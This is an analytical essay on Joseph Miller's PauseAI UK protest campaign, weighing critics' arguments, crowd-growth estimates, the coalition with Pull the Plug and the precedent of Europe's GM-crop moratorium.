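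Some researchers told Miller that protesting was not their comparative advantage, meaning that they would do more good by doing research. He replied that the main skill a protest requires is being willing to do something weird, and that an extra person makes a large difference when crowds are so small. He is right that a couple of hours every few months takes almost no time away from a researcher's work. This shows that researchers should attend occasionally, but it does little to settle whether they should spend their careers on campaigning, as Miller has largely done.

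### The exchange with Rudolf

The most serious challenge to Miller's preference for public protest came from Rudolf, in a comment on the 2024 post. Another reader had suggested that people could support PauseAI for now and stop if circumstances changed. Rudolf doubted that it was so easy. He argued that support for a movement can produce a bigger version of it that nobody can contain, and that movements tend to follow whatever ideas spread best. Miller agreed that supporters might "unleash a force which you cannot control tomorrow". His post had already said that today's small movement would be the foundation of a much larger one.

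Rudolf also thought that people overrate what populist activism has done for complicated problems. He considered environmentalism a necessary cause with fairly straightforward science and huge successes, but he was unsure whether it had done more good than harm, because bad reasoning had also led the movement to spend enormous effort opposing nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He contrasted the movement with the analysts at RAND, an American think tank, who had great influence on nuclear strategy, and with effective altruism, which had gained a striking amount of power with almost no popular appeal. He concluded that protest works best against simple, widespread oppression, and that progress on technical questions usually comes from experts who can discuss the details with decision-makers.

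Miller called this "probably the best argument against PauseAI". He replied that Rudolf was considering the dangers of protest but forgetting the dangers of doing nothing, which Miller thought were worse because governments were on course to let companies take terrible gambles. He offered his own list of successes: the abolitionists, the suffragettes, the civil rights movement, Gay Pride, and the campaign over the American XL Bully, a dog breed that Britain has banned.

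The first four are campaigns against oppression, and Rudolf had already said that protest is good at fighting it. The campaign against the dog is a better comparison because it also sought to ban something dangerous, but banning a breed in one country is much easier than getting rival powers to stop an industry. Rudolf's examples also have problems. RAND's influence did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads. And part of effective altruism's power over AI comes from its people working at Anthropic, where Miller thought they were changing very little.

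Miller also argued that AI is an easier issue than climate change because people don't need to understand alignment, only that it is dangerous to create something smarter than yourself. He added that the demand is hard to distort because with PauseAI "the policy proposal is right there in the name". He's probably right about distortion, but Rudolf complained that environmentalists fought hard for the wrong thing, and "no nuclear power" is as clear a demand as "pause AI". A simple demand can also leave difficult choices to someone else, such as whether a pause covers chips, algorithms or only large training runs. That choice could decide whether a pause works, and protests won't settle it.

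Miller's best reply is about political will. He wrote that people made careful arguments about pandemics long before Covid, yet the world's institutions still failed to prepare, and that an emotional mass movement with dubious reasoning would probably have helped. He added other sensible policies that make little progress, such as starting school later and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Rudolf hoped that more thoughtful debate would make the right answer more likely to win in the long run, and Miller asked what happens if we don't have very long.

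This shows that good arguments are often not enough, but since nobody marched for any of these policies, it doesn't show that a movement would have succeeded where they failed. Still, Rudolf's route depends on decision-makers listening to experts even when doing so is against their interests, and Google's conduct in 2025 gives little reason to expect that. Experts could design a pause, and a movement could make politicians want one. The two men disagree most about whether a movement that large would still listen to the experts, and Miller admitted in the same discussion that he was quite uncertain how much careful reasoning to give up for a larger movement.

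### Leave or stay?

By autumn 2026, people inside the companies were having much the same argument. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He admitted that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he called this motivated reasoning. A safety researcher at a frontier company faces the same temptation, and a large salary adds to it.

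Others have chosen to work inside AI companies, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who explained his move from a grant-maker to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. His job there was to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how Claude should behave. As long as Anthropic builds Claude, somebody will do that job, and the world is presumably better off if that person worries about the outcome.

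Staff who stay can also speak up, and they can keep objecting, whereas they can resign only once. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, other researchers had already left AI companies with similar warnings. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, his resignation was different because key people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt within both OpenAI and Anthropic.

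People inside the AI companies have had some effect. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported that in July more than 1,290 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the American government to help build tools for a verifiable brake on AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. In 2024 Miller wanted Anthropic to call for a government-enforced pause, and this was a step in that direction. It counts against his claim that such people make very little difference.

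But the letter asked for the means to slow down later. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's response that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future". By mid-September the heads of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Still, insiders had changed their companies' statements much more than their releases. The same issue covers OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra and concerns that it was harder to monitor for misbehaviour.

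Alex Turner's experience at Google is also discouraging. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* recounts that Turner tried to stop the company from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons, but failed and resigned. DeepMind had set a condition against such uses when it sold itself to Google, but even that did not hold.

Miller has said little about whether safety researchers should work at these companies. His comments on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, concern technical questions, and he does not seem to have told anyone there to take or refuse such a job. His remarks about Claude 3 come closest, since they imply that a safety-minded employee achieves little, but he did not ask Anthropic to leave the AI race. Nor does he ask researchers to resign before they protest. He hoped that almost everyone in London's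 AI safety community would join his march in November 2026, and some of them work for the companies he wants to stop.

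## Why does Miller think protest can bring about a pause?

Miller turned to protest partly because other approaches seemed inadequate to him. In his 2024 post on why he was doing PauseAI, he called mass protest "Plan B". He wrote that few alignment researchers expected to have robust solutions by the time OpenAI began training GPT-6, that most people working on AI governance had modest goals, and that hardly anyone was asking how to stop OpenAI from building GPT-6.

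Protest appeals to Miller mainly because it needs no new ideas and nobody's permission. Alignment may need a scientific breakthrough, and a governance proposal needs a minister or chief executive to accept it. Anyone can organise a march, and earlier movements have left detailed instructions. He wrote that enough people in the streets force politicians to act.

That last claim is too strong. In February 2003, about a million people marched through London against the invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion the following month. Tony Blair thought the alliance with Washington mattered more than the protest. A government that thinks AI will determine which nations are powerful could easily disregard protests too.

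Miller also thinks AI is unusually easy to protest against. Climate campaigners want to rebuild the whole energy system, whereas he wants to ban something that does not exist yet, and "about 0% of the population deeply cares" whether anyone builds it. He made the same comparison outside Downing Street in September 2026, telling Foot that he was not asking people to stop using energy. He admits that people may be giving up large future benefits, but doubts that many will be upset about losing something they have never had.

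Miller wrote in 2024 that most people supported a pause, and polls from the year before mostly support this. In a YouGov survey for the campaign group ControlAI, 60 per cent of British respondents backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and more than half of Americans favoured pausing at least some kinds of AI development. Fewer than one American in 200 named AI as the most important political issue, though the same was true of Medicare, which Americans certainly care about. Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, so these polls are weak evidence of how many people would march or change their vote.

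### Sugar, and the next ChatGPT moment

Miller's favourite example of organised pressure is the American sugar lobby. He quotes a politician who made a wisecrack to a sugar lobbyist about how the industry treats taxpayers, but didn't seriously plan to act on it. The politician's phone rang for five weeks. Callers said they made pumps, plugs or boxes for sugar producers and that he was threatening their jobs, and mayors rang about the employers their towns depended on. Miller concluded that his movement needs to "become the Sugar Lobby".

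The story shows that a small group can frighten a politician about something most voters ignore. But the callers had wages at stake. If a pause prevents extinction, everybody benefits equally, including people who never made a phone call, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. The people whose incomes depend on frontier AI mostly work for AI companies or sell them chips and electricity, so they resemble the sugar industry much more than PauseAI does. Miller's best answer is that people will behave differently once they feel that AI threatens their own jobs or lives.

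He expects that to happen suddenly. When ChatGPT came out, the public noticed AI almost overnight, and alignment researchers were not ready to use the attention. Miller thinks there will be another such moment, and that people tend to react too late to exponential growth. A small group that already exists could help people react sooner and give newcomers something to join.

His June 2026 post turns this into a model. Each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI, and these thresholds follow a bell curve. As AI improves, more people cross their thresholds without PauseAI having to persuade them. If *E* is the evidence so far, *μ* the average threshold and *σ* the standard deviation, the share who worry is Φ((*E* − *μ*)/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the evidence is three standard deviations below the average threshold, about 0.13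 per cent of people worry. As the evidence rises by one standard deviation at a time, the share grows to 2.3 per cent, then 16, then 50. Growth is therefore very fast at first but slows well before everyone is convinced. Worrying doesn't by itself make people march, which is why Miller sees his group's job as turning concern into action.

Miller sketches two ways protest could lead to a pause. In one, PauseAI UK has 10,000 highly dedicated volunteers and dominates lobbying on AI. Every MP has 20 of them in their constituency, who send emails and go to meetings together. (With 650 constituencies, that would take 13,000 volunteers.) After a *warning shot*, meaning a serious but survivable AI disaster that alerts the public, they contact every major newspaper and protest daily wherever the prime minister goes. In the other, protests keep doubling in size until a disaster makes millions of people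 fear for their lives, and a million of them march through Westminster. In both, the prime minister finally agrees to open negotiations for a worldwide pause.

### How fast are the protests growing?

Miller says that before mid-2025 no PauseAI protest in Britain had drawn 50 people. The march through King's Cross on 28 February 2026 was much bigger, but the counts vary. PauseAI (2026) put it at "more than 300". Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported an estimated 300 at the peak, and a whole-day figure of 500 from the march's co-organiser, Pull the Plug, that included people at the assembly afterwards. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer who marched wrote of "thousands", which is hard to believe because both organisers counted hundreds. Miller called the figure of 300 highly uncertain because nobody could see the whole crowd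 at once.

The next big protest, at the gates of Downing Street, followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Koopman (2026) reported the resignation on 9 September in *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Foot dates the protest to Tuesday 15 September, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to Wednesday the 16th. There seems to be no published headcount.

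Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that a PauseAI rally on 21 November drew around 1,000 people and that PauseAI described it as its largest to date. Mills mentions the rally only in passing, in an article about a different march, and does not say who counted the crowd or which city it was in. The figure is plausible, since Miller had been planning a London march for that month, but it is less reliable than the February counts.

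In his June post, Miller estimated very roughly that attendance was doubling every seven months. Starting from *N*₀ people, that predicts *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/7) after *t* months. The gap between the February march and the November rally was about 8.7 months, so 300 people should have become a little over 700. A turnout of 1,000 beats that, and also beats his stated aim of at least doubling the February march. But the result depends on which February count one uses:

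| February count | Predicted for November | Doubling time if 1,000 came |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (a critic's estimate of those who came for PauseAI) | about 360 | 3.2 months |
| 300 (peak crowd) | about 710 | 5 months |
| 500 (whole day) | about 1,190 | 8.7 months |

Going from 1,000 to a million takes about ten more doublings. At seven months each, that would take nearly six years, until September 2032. The date would be the summer of 2029 at the fastest rate in the table and early 2034 at the slowest, a gap that comes from a disagreement about how to count one crowd.

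There are other reasons to distrust the curve. PauseAI's February press release quotes Miller as saying that every protest was bigger than the last, but attendance had dipped in February 2025. He later explained that he had been busy and had put far less work into organising that one, and that turnout always depends strongly on this work. The curve may therefore partly reflect how much time Miller had. The biggest jump also came when a second organisation joined, and the November rally followed exceptionally heavy publicity. With so few protests, and another explanation for each large change, nobody can tell whether growth is exponential. Miller more or less accepts this. He said he did not want people to take the seven-month figure seriously, only to see that protests were growing and that the growth was accelerating.

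The September surge is a better test of his idea that a small group can absorb a wave of public alarm. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days, which a group without a website and a recognisable name could hardly have managed. Two months later, about 1,000 people came to the rally. If all the sign-ups were British, at most about one in 20 of them came, and some of the people at the rally must have been members already. But some of those who signed up may have lived abroad or far from the rally, and even one in 20 would make PauseAI UK several times larger than it was in June.

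### Half a per cent

The most careful challenge to Miller's scenarios came in the comments on his June post, from a reader he addressed as Michael, apparently the film-maker Michaël Trazzi. PauseAI UK had held a screening in Parliament of Trazzi's documentary about a Californian AI bill. He was a friendly critic who called Miller one of the most competent people in the field and wanted the group to get funding.

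Trazzi began with the attendance figures. Miller's post said that PauseAI and Pull the Plug had equal numbers at the February march, which would mean only about 150 people had come to demand a pause. Trazzi's counts of such protesters over time were roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150, which did not look to him like a clear exponential. (Between late 2023 and February 2026, the numbers doubled about every ten months on average.) Miller thought 150 was a slight underestimate, because PauseAI had more sign-ups and many people were there for both groups.

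Trazzi then granted the seven-month doubling for the sake of argument and extended it to February 2029, when some forecasters expect AI to surpass top human experts. That gave a protest of about 10,000 people. To reach a million, a warning shot would have to multiply the crowd by 100. He gave a 0.5 chance that the doubling continues, a 0.1 chance of a big enough warning shot, and a 0.1 chance that the government acts because of the protest:

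0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

Miller replied that a warning shot and a government response are far from independent, since a government is fairly likely to act after a disaster. He also put the chance of a warning shot at about 0.3, which alone raises the product to 1.5 per cent. He gave no number for the government's response. If it were 0.5, for illustration, the product would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent. Even if the government were certain to act, the product would be 15 per cent with Trazzi's figure for the doubling, and Miller did not offer a higher one.

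Miller's point about independence is right, but it matters less than it seems to, because Trazzi had asked how likely the government was to act *on the protest*. His last factor therefore already assumed a huge march after a disaster, and they disagree only about whether 0.1 is too low for that situation. It probably is, since a prime minister who ignored a million frightened people after an AI disaster would be taking a large political risk, though Iraq shows that prime ministers sometimes take it. Trazzi may have the stronger argument about the warning shot. He meant a disaster large enough to multiply protests a hundredfold, and a 0.3 chance of some alarming disaster does not imply a 0.3 chance of one that large.

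Trazzi pointed out that one would also have to ask whether the march would have happened without PauseAI, and how much influence Britain has over a treaty. Miller noted that London has consistently had the biggest AI protests of any city, but admitted that there were "a million confounders". Two obvious ones are that Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and hundreds of AI safety researchers live there.

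The other scenario is also a long way off. In June, Miller had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. He estimated a 20 per cent chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms the world, rising to about 50 per cent if he had ten staff. A dedicated volunteer here gives five hours a month, including time at protests. Growing from 100 people to 10,000 takes between six and seven doublings, or almost four years at the seven-month rate. Miller was raising money when he made these estimates, which is a reason for some caution about the jump from 20 to 50 per cent.

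When Trazzi asked about the group's lobbying so far, Miller confirmed that only two MPs and one peer had come to the screening, along with four or five parliamentary staff. But he believed that three MPs had used PauseAI UK's notes in a December 2025 debate on AI safety, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled the group's proposed amendment to a cyber security bill. This is a respectable result for an organisation that costs about £100,000 a year, and it supports the sugar-lobby approach better than the evidence about sugar does. But the amendment was a far smaller request than a pause, and no powerful industry had much reason to fight it.

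### Marching with Pull the Plug

Pull the Plug's aims are quite different from Miller's. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started Pull the Plug in late 2025 with Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor. The group's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* objects to misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work and environmental damage from data centres. It asks for regulation and democratic oversight but does not mention a pause.

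Miller's reason for joining forces goes back to his 2024 post. Matthew, the commenter who preferred to pause later, said he might attend protests with clear, reasonable demands if the protesters did not complain much about lost jobs or copyright. Miller replied that anyone who will march only with well-informed people who agree with them is choosing small protests. Most people worry far more about jobs than about extinction, and he thought that insisting on perfect reasoning would make recruitment ten times harder.

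Miller raised the coalition with other people in AI safety shortly before the march. In a February 2026 entry in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* (2023), a running thread of short forum posts, he wrote that the vast majority of them favour big-tent protests in theory but have misgivings when they meet groups that do not emphasise extinction. He had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with. He had also kept PauseAI UK's brand distinct from Pull the Plug's, and PauseAI UK had its own demands about slowing frontier development. PauseAI's separate registration page listed Miller and Matilda da Rui as hosts and advertised the first coalition march of AI activist groups.

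Keeping the demands separate protects the written message, but it doesn't determine what the marchers care about. Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators who feared for their work and many people worried about data centres and water. One man with a degree in computational intelligence did mention extinction. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, told the marchers they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down.

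They agree less than that suggests. Miller's pause would leave existing chatbots and image generators running, so it would do almost nothing for an illustrator who has already lost commissions. A government could satisfy much of the crowd by paying artists for their work and restricting a few data centres, without touching frontier training. In 2024 Miller acknowledged the danger that a large movement which misunderstands the problem will eventually want the wrong thing. He thought a pause was a big and stable enough target to answer most people's concerns, but it doesn't answer the illustrators'.

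The arrangement seems to have stayed loose. On 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI's rally, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people to Downing Street using the same name as the February march, but Mills does not list PauseAI among the organisers.

### A moratorium that protesters won

The most encouraging precedent is the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. A researcher who had joined AI protests studied it in 2023 to see what AI campaigners could learn. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had barely heard of GM technology. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 46 to 65 per cent in France. Supermarkets dropped GM products, several countries imposed their own bans, and from 1999 the European Union approved no new GM crops for about three years. The researcher found no marches of tens of thousands, but small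 stunts got plenty of coverage. In one, protesters dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters.

Shocks that had little to do with GM food helped too, especially mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. The study calls these *trigger events*, which dramatise a problem without necessarily harming anyone, and suggests that a strike by AI safety researchers might have the same effect. Coxon's resignation was close to a strike, and it brought PauseAI UK more sign-ups than three years of protests had, so the surge Miller wants may not require a disaster.

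The campaigners also had advantages that Miller lacks. Green parties sat in several governments. Each country could act alone, whereas a pause needs rival powers to agree. Shoppers lost little when GM food disappeared, and supermarkets feared losing their business. But AI companies that spend heavily to build future systems have less to fear from a boycott. The researcher concluded that a pause would be hard to win in the short run, mainly because protesters had no allies in power. This has started to change in Britain, where dozens of parliamentarians now want international safeguards on superintelligence. In September Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said that the government should "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing AI, according to Foot. However, she was referring to insiders, and she promised international cooperation, which is much less than a pause.

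The campaign against GM crops was also one of Rudolf's examples of a movement fighting hard for the wrong thing. If he is right, the precedent shows that protest can stop a technology even when stopping it is unwise.

In their 2023 post, Miller and colleagues also worried that protest could backfire by making AI a partisan issue, and that polarisation might then stall legislation. Calling for a pause could also use up the influence that safety advocates had inside companies and governments. On the other hand, they thought an ambitious demand might make moderate regulation easier to pass.

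Miller's answer in 2026 is to keep PauseAI UK to a single issue, with neutral language, a measured tone and an absolute commitment to non-violence. His choice of partners makes this harder. The form for Pull the Plug's December march invites people to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, and a conservative who is frightened of superhuman AI might reasonably feel out of place. A pause has to survive changes of government in several countries, so losing one political side's support could hurt Miller's campaign more than a few hundred extra marchers would help it.
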